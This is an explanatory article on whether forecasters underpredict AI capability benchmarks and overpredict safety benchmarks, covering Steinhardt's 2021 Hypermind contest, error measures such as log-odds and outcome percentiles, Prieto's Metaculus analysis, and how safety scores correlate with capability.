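# Forecasting errors on AI capability benchmarks and AI safety benchmarks

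## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be wrong

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Every developer can run the same test, so benchmark scores give researchers a common record of progress. The state of the art is the best score any system has achieved by a given date. Since at least 2019, forecasters have tried to predict the state of the art months or years ahead, on platforms that collect predictions and score them once the result is known.

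If forecasters underestimate what AI systems can do and overestimate progress on making them safe, governments and developers have less time than they think. The results of a 2021 forecasting contest fit this pattern. AI systems beat the forecasts on three capability benchmarks but fell short on the one benchmark that measured resistance to attack. Whether the pattern holds in general depends on what such benchmarks measure and what counts as an error.

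### Kinds of benchmark

A capability benchmark tests what an AI system can do. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. In one problem, the task is to count the different pairs of marbles a boy could pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, and a program gives credit only if the final answer matches. In 2021 large language models got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems right. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. MMLU, another capability benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from high school, college and professional exams.

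A safety benchmark tests a property that people want for safety, such as robustness, which means that a system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. A computer stores each pixel's color as three numbers between 0 and 255, and an attacker may change each number by at most 8. Changes this small (researchers write the limit as 8/255) leave a cat looking like a cat. The classifier fails on an image if the attacker can find any permitted change that makes it answer incorrectly, such as "dog" for a cat. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack.

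Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built the leaderboard for this test, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used of its kind. An ordinary classifier on the leaderboard gets 94.78% of unaltered images right and 0% under attack. Nobody can check every permitted change, so researchers run a standard set of four attacks, AutoAttack, and count the images the classifier still gets right. These attacks can miss damaging changes, so the measured score is an upper bound, and a better attack can lower it years later. One 2024 entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack cut its score to 73.10%, behind another entry at 73.71%.

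Safety benchmarks also cover truthfulness, the tendency of a model not to assert falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, which counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. Lin and colleagues therefore also rated how informative the answers were.

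The line between capability and safety benchmarks is blurry. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave a group of chat models general capability scores based on twelve ordinary tests, then checked how closely the models' results on supposed safety tests correlated with those scores. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates a chatbot's answers in a way meant to match human preferences, compared with an average of 67.5% for capability benchmarks. A forecast of an MT-Bench score is therefore largely a forecast of capability, even if the test is labelled a safety benchmark.

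### How a question gets its answer

A forecasting question must be resolved, meaning that the actual result settles it under rules fixed in advance. A typical question, Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art), resolves as the highest MMLU accuracy that any eligible model has reached by June 30 of the year in question. Models trained specifically on MMLU data are ineligible. A model need not be public, but its result must appear in a paper or through a laboratory's official channel, and a named leaderboard settles doubtful cases.

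These rules can change the outcome a lot. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) lists the record on MATH for June 2023 as 69.6%. The paper that set this record also included a method that scored about ten points higher, but that result did not count because the developers had used training data the rules prohibited. Soon afterwards, a system that could write and run code reached 84.3%. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed over whether such a result should count on later questions, because the human comparison scores came from people without calculators.

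A record is also only the best *reported* score. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks, a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* resolved a question about the benchmark at 1.13, using one model's results on five of the seven tasks. Stronger models may have gone untested. The way a question is resolved can therefore account for an error of a few points by itself.

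### Who makes the forecasts

Hypermind is a platform that pays participants for accurate predictions. Metaculus is a larger public site that combines its members' predictions into one crowd forecast. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. Most of the tournament's questions concerned world politics, so the record does not show that superforecasters are good at predicting AI benchmarks. Domain experts, here people who work on AI, know the subject better but have often had less practice stating probabilities.

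Epoch AI analyzed predictions for 2025 from 421 survey respondents, most of whom found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, which is an unusual view.

Forecast accuracy depends partly on who makes the forecast. For MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself joint first, followed by domain experts, superforecasters and Hypermind. The comparison was partly indirect, because the experts and superforecasters had forecast results for 2024 rather than 2023. Still, if different groups forecast capability and safety benchmarks, a difference in their errors may reflect only who made the forecasts.

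### Measuring the error

Signed error is the outcome minus the forecast. When a forecast is a distribution of possible scores, analysts usually use its median. A positive error means the forecaster underpredicted progress, except on tests where lower scores are better. Analysts have to flip the sign of those errors before comparing them with errors on other tests.

In the Epoch AI analysis, for example, respondents predicted a score of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%, an error of +12.6 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%, an error of −7.1 points. The OSWorld error looks nearly twice as large as the SWE-bench Verified error.

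Percentage points are a poor ruler near the ends of the scale, though. A system that goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of its mistakes, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has removed half. Log-odds correct for this. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, they are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The step from 50% to 55% is then worth 0.20, and the step from 90% to 95% is worth 0.75. Measured as a difference in log-odds, the OSWorld error is +0.57 and the SWE-bench error is −0.55, so the two misses are about equally large.

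Capability and safety benchmarks often start from very different levels, so the choice between measuring in percentage points and in log-odds matters. In 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 66.6%. Ten more percentage points would have raised the log-odds by 1.0 on MATH and by 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, and near those limits a tiny change in the score produces a huge change in log-odds. The formula also treats 100% as the highest possible score, but faulty questions can make the real maximum lower. An estimated 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. Log-odds also don't apply to scores that aren't proportions, such as the 1.13 on RE-Bench.

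The date of a forecast matters, whichever measure of error is used. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked the Metaculus community what the record would be by 2025. The final crowd forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But the question stayed open for three years, until the day it resolved, and by then forecasters could look up most of the answer.

### Reading a whole forecast

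The outcome percentile reflects how sure the forecaster was, which signed error does not. It is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the actual result. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of about 60% next year. She gives a 5% chance that the score will be below 40%, a 25% chance that it will be below 52%, a 75% chance that it will be below 68%, and a 95% chance that it will be below 80%.

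| Actual result | Signed error (points) | Signed error (log-odds) | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | −0.81 | 5 |
| 52% | −8 | −0.33 | 25 |
| 68% | +8 | +0.35 | 75 |
| 80% | +20 | +0.98 | 95 |

An outcome percentile above 50 means the forecaster underpredicted progress, and one near 0 or 100 means the result surprised her. If she had been more confident and given a 95% chance of a score below 66%, a result of 68% would still be an error of +8 points, but the outcome percentile would rise from 75 to above 95.

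Capability results can also fall below the forecast. In February 2025, the crowd forecast for Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), a question about a very hard mathematics benchmark, had a median of 65.7% and a lower quartile of 52%. The record at the end of the year was 40.7%, which gives an error of −25 points and an outcome percentile below 25. Only 15 people had taken part. The median respondent in the AI Digest survey predicted 40% for the same benchmark and date, which was within one point of the result.

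### Bias, noise and overconfidence

A forecaster is biased if her errors tend to go in the same direction over many questions. Noise is error with no consistent direction, so it roughly cancels out in the average. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, so results fall above or below them more often than she expects.

Outcome percentiles can help tell these faults apart, because a forecaster with none of the faults produces a known pattern. Suppose her probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events to which she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Then, over many questions, a tenth of results will fall below the 10th percentile of her forecasts, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on, so her outcome percentiles will spread evenly between 0 and 100. In symbols, if *F* is the cumulative forecast distribution and the result *X* follows it, the chance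 that *F*(*X*) is at most *u* equals *u*, for every *u* between 0 and 1.

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes how outcome percentiles depart from the even spread. They cluster toward one end when forecasts are biased, at both ends when forecasts are overconfident, and in the middle when the ranges are too wide. Two or three questions are too few to show any of these patterns, and a single result at the 99th percentile could come from bias or overconfidence. On Hypermind it could also come from the software, since a participant recalled that the site had capped how wide a forecast could be.

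The problem is worse when forecasts and their errors are correlated. They often are, so Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of evenness in most practical settings. In June 2023, for example, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics held the record on MATH. A forecaster who failed to foresee GPT-4 would have been wrong about both benchmarks for the same reason.

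Opposite biases can also hide each other when forecasts are pooled. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no detectable departure from an even spread in the outcome percentiles of 69 resolved questions about AI. Splitting the questions by subject showed that the crowd had underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted computing power and the number of research papers. Testing whether forecasting errors differ between safety and capability would require a similar split, but none of the subject categories separated the two.

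### The claim in three parts

The claim that people underrate AI capability and overrate AI safety is a claim about an asymmetry, a systematic difference in signed error between capability questions and safety questions. In full it has three parts:

1. Errors on capability benchmarks lean positive: results tend to come in above the forecasts.
2. Errors on safety benchmarks lean negative: results tend to come in below the forecasts.
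3. The difference between the two averages is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

Positive errors on capability do not imply negative errors on safety. If forecasters underpredict every kind of progress by 0.4 in log-odds, they are too cautious about AI in general, and there is no asymmetry. If they instead underpredict capability by 0.8 and safety by 0.1, there is an asymmetry, but they have still underpredicted safety, so lowering their safety forecasts would make those forecasts worse.

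When there are few questions, chance could plausibly explain an apparent bias in the forecasts. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, half of all results fall below the median, so one disappointing result on a safety benchmark is about as informative as one coin toss. A result far out in the tail is stronger evidence, provided the forecast range reflected the forecaster's real uncertainty. Showing that safety results tend to fall below forecasts requires a fair number of scored safety forecasts, on benchmarks whose record scores do not all move together.

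## The view that forecasters overrate safety progress

The view grew out of a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks for June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first year's results exceeded the forecasts on capability and fell short of them on safety. Proponents of the view think people make the same errors well beyond this contest.

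### The contest

The capability benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognize actions in short videos of people handling objects. The safety benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, paid for the contest, and Hypermind ran it. The 60 to 70 participants gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both the accuracy of their central guesses and how much uncertainty they had allowed for. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, divided among the four yearly deadlines, with more money for the later ones. Hypermind's forecasters are typically paid under a proper scoring rule, which means they earn the most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. Entries closed at the end of September 2021, so every forecast was made at least nine months before the first deadline.

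### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) | Signed error (log-odds) | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% range |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | Upper part, inside the 90% range |
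| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | Lower part, inside the 90% range |

The 90% range is the range of scores that the crowd gave a 90% chance of containing the result. The MATH and MMLU results were both above it, so their outcome percentiles were above 95. The other two results were some way from the middle of the distribution, but the crowd had given scores like them a real chance.

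MATH was the biggest miss by far. The crowd expected the best system to get about one answer right for every seven wrong, but it got as many right as wrong. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was 16% lower than forecast. In log-odds, that miss was larger than the one on the video benchmark, where the result was higher than forecast.

The average capability error is +0.83 in log-odds, 1.0 above the error on robustness. Much of that difference comes from the MATH benchmark. Without it, the average capability error falls to +0.28, still 0.46 above the robustness error.

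Comparing each forecast with the record at the time makes the contrast sharper. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, so the crowd expected a gain of 5.8 points over the year. The actual gain was 43.4 points, more than seven times the forecast. On CIFAR-10, the crowd expected robust accuracy to rise by 3.8 points from about 66.6%, but the record in June 2022 was still 66.6%.

The error of −3.8 points on CIFAR-10 looks small beside the +37.6 on MATH, but the result was about as bad as it could get for anyone who expected progress on robustness, because the record did not improve at all. A record normally stays the same or rises (on CIFAR-10 it can fall if someone finds a better attack, but that is uncommon), so a forecaster who expects a gain of 3.8 points can overpredict by about 3.8 points at most. On MATH, the crowd could have underpredicted by as much as 87 points. The crowd had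 not ruled out a year without progress on CIFAR-10, so the result was disappointing but not a shock.

The MATH result also depended on the date the question resolved. Google announced its 50.3% score that same day, June 30, 2022, which Steinhardt understood to be a coincidence. The score came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on a large amount of mathematical text. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. If the question had resolved one day earlier, the result would have been nearly six points below the forecast, and the crowd would have overrated progress on a capability benchmark as well.

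Holders of the view can fairly reply that Minerva would have been just as capable if it had been announced a day later. It would then have beaten the crowd's forecast for June 2023, which was only 21%, by a wide margin. Still, the pattern of three results above the forecast and one below it depended on a one-day difference in timing.

### Checks on the forecasters

When Steinhardt published the results, he considered whether weaknesses in the contest could explain the errors. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question, which may not have been enough to make people work hard. Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the distributions could be, and most participants were used to questions about world politics. He still concluded that the progress on MATH was surprising, because other people with fewer of these handicaps had also failed to predict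 it.

In August 2021, forecasters expected more progress on MATH than Steinhardt would have predicted himself. Their central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt wrote that these figures seemed "wild" to him, and that he wasn't sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Even so, he assumed that the forecasters were right and raised his own expectations of AI progress. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast in 2022, so the forecasters had also expected far too little progress.

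Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse still, because he thought they expected slower progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond any model's abilities. But nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions in advance, and Steinhardt's opinion of the researchers improved a year later, when AI experts' formal forecasts beat those of generalists. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he attributed some of the change to effort, because his earlier impression had come from hallway conversations.

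Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on general questions, had entered the contest and published his predictions. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, covering 2020 to 2022, he reports an average Brier score of 0.23 over 964 forecasts on 139 questions, compared with a median of 0.301 for other participants. The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened, so lower is better. He also led the overall rankings on INFER, a forecasting site where about 50 professionals competed in the 2021 season.

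Lifland did no better than the crowd on MATH. Steinhardt wrote that the result, 50.3%, was further out in Lifland's distribution than in the crowd's, but Steinhardt had mistakenly used the chart for a different question. Lifland supplied the right chart and said it was "not really more flattering". His MATH forecast was narrower than the software allowed. With better software he would have given high scores more weight, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He thought the software might have mattered more on MMLU, where he gave a 40% chance that a freer choice of distribution would have put the result inside his 90% range.

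Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters to which Lifland belonged. He chose the team for its interest in AI and its record, which included finishing first in INFER's first two seasons. The team used a program that let it enter a distribution of any shape. It gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. The team did not forecast 2022 itself, but it would presumably have considered such a score much less likely for that year. The record had passed 94% by the start of 2025, when Barnett's Metaculus question resolved.

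Some of the surprise was probably avoidable. One reader of the results pointed out that people had tested few systems on MATH by mid-2021, so a low record was weak evidence of how hard the problems would be for the next system. The reader suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who started from cases like that would have had a wider distribution for MATH, and the reader thought even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance. The reader admitted that this was easy to say in hindsight.

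These checks make it hard to blame the MATH error on low pay or clumsy software. They don't weaken those explanations for the robustness error, because Steinhardt's own surprise, Lifland's error and the Samotsvety forecast all concerned mathematics. Steinhardt cited no second group that had also overestimated progress on robustness.

### From one result to a general claim

Steinhardt called the robustness result "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that "machine learning capabilities are progressing quickly, while safety properties are progressing slowly". He hoped more people would work on safety so that it could keep pace.

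Slow progress on safety does not by itself show that forecasters overrate it, because they could have predicted the slow pace correctly. In the contest, however, forecasters expected a safety property to improve, and it did not. People who hold this view argue that if forecasters with money at stake were too hopeful about a well-studied robustness test, they may also be too hopeful about safety problems that are harder to measure.

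Not everyone who used the contest concluded that forecasters overrate safety progress. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), a talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, dealt mainly with the MATH benchmark and what people should and shouldn't infer from it. The claim about safety spread in another way.

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute was running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of catastrophes such as nuclear war and human extinction from AI. They worked in teams, and each team wrote up its members' arguments. One team, discussing human extinction from AI, argued that safety research was not keeping up with capability. It cited the Hypermind results as an "isolated, but illustrative, data point", noting that forecasters had overpredicted progress only on the one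 benchmark "somewhat related to AI safety".

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (2023), a write-up of the tournament's AI forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, quotes the remark in a footnote to the point that safety research is falling behind. The write-up was collecting participants' arguments on both sides, so the words "isolated, but illustrative" are the team's judgment, and neither Hadshar nor the institute endorsed them.

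Other participants read the evidence differently. *AI forecasting two years in* records that one of them cited the same contest only as a warning not to underestimate progress on MATH. Hadshar and the institute quote another team that suspected the opposite bias on safety: that people tend to "under-forecast 'defense'" when a situation is very uncertain and has no good precedent. The team pointed to growing interest in AI safety as a reason to expect breakthroughs. Neither team based its generalization on more than a handful of cases.

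The claim reappeared in 2024 in a dispute about strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in his report *Situational Awareness* that AI far beyond human ability could arrive within years and that the US government should take charge of building it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of such systems, wrote a response. He agreed that the technology was probably 5 to 15 years away rather than 50, but he thought Aschenbrenner was much too hopeful that anyone could control it.

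In the discussion below his response, Bensinger wrote that he found the plan hard to believe in because it needed major scientific breakthroughs in a very short time, in a field that had been slow so far, and because it needed a large government bureaucracy to make almost no mistakes. To support his point about the field's slowness, he wrote that forecasters in recent years had been surprised by how slowly "safety/robustness/etc." progressed and how quickly capabilities advanced.

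A reader who had never heard of such safety forecasts asked for a link. Another guessed that Bensinger meant the footnote in the tournament write-up, traced it to Steinhardt's results, and reported finding no other predictions. Bensinger confirmed that he had been thinking of those results.

All three statements rest on one robustness benchmark's result in one year, but the wording became broader over time. Steinhardt called the result somewhat worrying. The tournament team described it as isolated and only somewhat related to safety. By 2024, Bensinger was describing a general surprise about safety that had lasted for years. He may still be right, but the later statements are not additional evidence, and a reader who sees all three could easily count the same result three times.

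### Why the claim matters to its holders

Many plans for advanced AI depend on researchers learning to make a dangerous system safe before someone builds it. People who think forecasters overrate safety progress also suspect that they underrate capability progress. If both are true, the errors add up, and researchers are more likely to be too late than the forecasts suggest.

Suppose a government expects AI systems with some dangerous ability in ten years and a reliable way to control them in seven, which leaves a margin of three years. If the dangerous ability comes two years early or the control method comes two years late, the margin shrinks to one year. If both happen, the dangerous systems arrive in year eight and the control method in year nine, so for a year there is no reliable way to control them. A planner who had allowed for only one of these errors would have thought the plan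 was safe.

Both errors would make Aschenbrenner's plan harder to carry out. In his scenario, developers would use AI systems somewhat better than human researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, while the United States tried to stay ahead of its rivals. Faster progress on capability would leave less time for this work, and slower progress on safety would leave more of it to do. Bensinger expected the US project to have only weeks or months to decide whether it could trust each new kind of system and its research. Aschenbrenner himself called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", though possibly the only one available.

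Bensinger wanted governments to agree to ban developing AI smarter than humans until researchers understood it far better. Such a ban would not need a safety breakthrough by a particular date, so it would be much less sensitive to the suspected error in safety forecasts. It would still be sensitive to the error in capability forecasts, because governments would have to act before anyone built the dangerous system. One reader objected that persuading every important government to take part was wildly improbable, and that the effort would take time and influence away from making institutions more careful. The forecasting claim can't settle that disagreement by itself, because it doesn't address how likely governments are to cooperate.

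How much the claim should change a plan also depends on how optimistic the planner already was. Another reader of Bensinger's response cited a survey in which alignment researchers said whether they agreed that their field was on track to solve alignment before AI reached general human ability. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". A correction for excessive optimism about safety would matter less to those researchers than to a government counting on their success.

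## Two rival views: too little evidence, or a different dividing line

One can accept every number from the contest and still doubt that forecasters overrate safety progress. Four results may be too few to show that forecasters err differently on capability and safety benchmarks. Or their errors may depend on some other difference between the questions.

### Could it have been chance?

The argument from chance starts from four results, of which three beat the forecast and one, on the robustness benchmark, fell short. If a benchmark's subject has no effect on the error, all four were equally likely to fall short. Given that exactly one did, the chance that it was the robustness benchmark is one in four. This is true even if forecasters generally underpredict progress. If each result falls short independently with probability *p*, the probability that a particular benchmark is the only one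 to do so is *p*(1 − *p*)³, which is the same for all four.

A one-in-four coincidence is some evidence of an asymmetry, though weak. Suppose that capability results beat the forecast three times in four, while safety results fall short three times in four. When exactly one of the four results falls short, it will be the robustness result 75% of the time, compared with 25% if there were no asymmetry. Someone who gave this asymmetry a 20% chance before the contest should give it about 43% afterwards.

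Even that may be too much, because the four results were probably not independent. MATH and MMLU both test language models, and a better language model tends to score higher on both. If the two always beat or missed their forecasts together, the single disappointment could only have been video or robustness, and it would be robustness half the time by chance. The same person would then end up at about 31%.

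The size of the robustness error is also weak evidence. In log-odds, the crowd missed by −0.18 on robustness and by +0.12 on video, and both results fell inside its 90% range. Few people would conclude from the video result that forecasters underrate progress in video recognition, and the robustness result is only slightly stronger evidence that they overrate progress in robustness. The contest also had only one safety question, so we can't tell how much errors on safety questions vary, and the error on a second one might have been +0.5.

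Minerva's timing is a bigger problem for anyone who averages the errors. If Google had announced the model a day later, the MATH record at the deadline would have been near 7%, and the error would have been about −0.67 in log-odds, more than three times the robustness miss. The average capability error would have been −0.04 instead of +0.83, and the gap between capability and robustness would have shrunk from 1.0 to 0.14. Two benchmarks would have beaten their forecasts, and two, MATH and robustness, would have fallen short.

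The sign of a single year's error can therefore depend on whether a jump falls before or after the deadline. That doesn't make the MATH error an accident, because the delay would only have moved it to 2023. The same timing problem can affect robust accuracy, because that record also changes only when someone publishes a better classifier.

### Doubts about the software and the forecasters

Hypermind's software is another possible source of error. Participants drew a curve with a single peak by choosing the peak's position, the curve's width and its skew. The software capped the width on some questions, and Lifland complained that the limits varied for no good reason. A cap makes forecast ranges too narrow, so an ordinary result can land in the tail. This could reasonably explain a result just outside the 90% range, but it does not explain well why three results were above the forecast and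 one below, because narrowing a curve need not move its middle up or down.

Restricting forecasts to a single peak may have done more harm. In 2021 a sensible forecast for MATH might have had one peak near the existing record, in case nobody made a serious attempt, and another much higher. Metaculus lets its members combine several curves to make such a forecast, but Hypermind did not. For robust accuracy, the record seldom falls and sometimes stays the same, so a careful forecaster would have assigned some probability to exactly no change, which a smooth curve cannot do.

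Another participant recalled that the site showed the current record next to the question, and suspected that this led poorly informed forecasters to lower their forecasts towards it. If so, it would have lowered the forecasts on all four benchmarks. That could explain part of the error on MATH, but it would have brought the robustness forecast closer to the result.

Steinhardt's main reply was that forecasters without these handicaps had missed the MATH result too. He also doubted that the crowd lacked an obvious field-specific skill, because its forecast was closer than his own would have been.

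He later conceded, in an online discussion of forecasting grants, that the participants seemed in retrospect not to be very good at AI questions, or else had not tried hard enough. He guessed that without Open Philanthropy's money he would have hired Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, instead of Hypermind. But he noted that strong forecasters who specialized in AI had also been surprised. He had no similar evidence from other forecasters for the robustness error, so the argument that chance explains the error is strongest there.

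### The Metaculus tournament

Under the second rival view, errors still differ by kind of question, and the best evidence for this view comes from a larger set of forecasts. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress, which Metaculus and Hypermind ran in parallel. Open Philanthropy listed hardware and supercomputing, benchmarks, research trends, and economic impact as the themes for the questions, but not safety.

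Prieto analyzed the Metaculus half. Between 25 and 100 forecasters answered each question, predicting results from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. They covered benchmark records, computing power (for example, the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers), the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning, and economic figures such as the market value of technology companies.

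For each question, Prieto took the crowd forecast when the question closed and calculated the outcome percentile. He reversed the scale on tests where a lower number means progress, then pooled all 69 percentiles and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether they departed from an even spread. The test measures the largest gap between the share of results below any given percentile and the share expected under perfect calibration. With 69 questions, the gap must reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The gap was smaller than that, so the pooled forecasts showed no detectable bias.

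The categories told a different story. Benchmark results tended to fall in the upper part of the forecast distributions, while results on computing power and paper counts tended to fall in the lower part. Economic results were slightly low, but chance could explain that. Prieto compared the categories in two ways:

- He calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average outcome percentile in each category. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the one for economic questions by only two percentage points.
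- He ran a regression with benchmarks as the baseline. The other three categories all came out lower, each with a *p*-value below 0.01, which means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times.

Both methods treat the questions as independent, but many weren't. A jump in the price of graphics chips, for example, affects several questions about computing power at once. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked whether the biases were a statistical accident or likely to last. Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He was less sure about the other categories, because the biggest misses on computing power came from a rise in chip prices, which pandemic supply problems and cryptocurrency mining could probably explain.

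He also doubted that the benchmark bias would continue, because forecasters might already have learned to expect more, as he had. Metaculus then opened a question asking how much its forecasts would continue to underestimate AI benchmarks.

Prieto had other reservations. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Some of the measures had no clear connection to AI, since most of the fastest supercomputers run scientific simulations, and a six-month count of papers may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

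The crowd was not very accurate either. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on Metaculus. Mühlbacher thought the comparison a little unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for the site.

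Other data from Metaculus are less clear. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak signs of the opposite bias, with the crowd expecting too much progress. He also looked at 34 questions from 2019 and early 2020, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no bias, but he had too few questions to split them by subject.

Bad luck with deadlines doesn't seem to explain the largest errors Prieto reviewed. None looked to him like a case where a paper beat the record by a wide margin the day before resolution. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often badly wrong. Results fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, while a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

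All this weakens the case that the robustness result reveals something special about safety. The Metaculus crowd also forecast too high on supercomputers and paper counts, and neither measures safety. Prieto suggested that AI may advance surprisingly fast on well-defined benchmarks while attention and practical effects lag behind. That can't fully explain the errors, because the Hypermind crowd also overpredicted robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a well-defined benchmark with fixed images, a fixed limit on the attacker and a public leaderboard, so some other difference must separate it from MATH.

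### Which safety scores rise with capability

One candidate is whether a score improves when AI systems become more capable in general. Ren and colleagues measured this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. They began with a table, *B*, that had a row for each model and a column for each of their twelve capability tests, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is

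(*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*.

The score gives more weight to tests that separate strong models from weak ones than a simple average would. Among 26 chat models, this one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the capability results. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking by each safety score. A correlation of 100% means the more capable of two models always has the better safety score, and −100% means it always has the worse one. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

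For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives some of their results, with every safety score expressed so that higher is safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognizes naturally confusing photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
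| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Attacks on ImageNet photographs | Recognizes photographs that an attacker has altered | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

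ImageNet-A and the attacks on ImageNet both go by the name of robustness, yet they have opposite relations to capability. In the attacks, the limit on changes was 8/255, the same as on CIFAR-10. The closest relative of the contest's robustness benchmark was therefore a test on which more capable classifiers did somewhat worse. (The comparison covered 63 classifiers that had all received training against such attacks.)

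Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of behavior may not. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments had often been a poor guide to them.

Even the choice of formula can matter. Take measures of how well calibrated a model is. If a model states a confidence of *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, its average Brier score is

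(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

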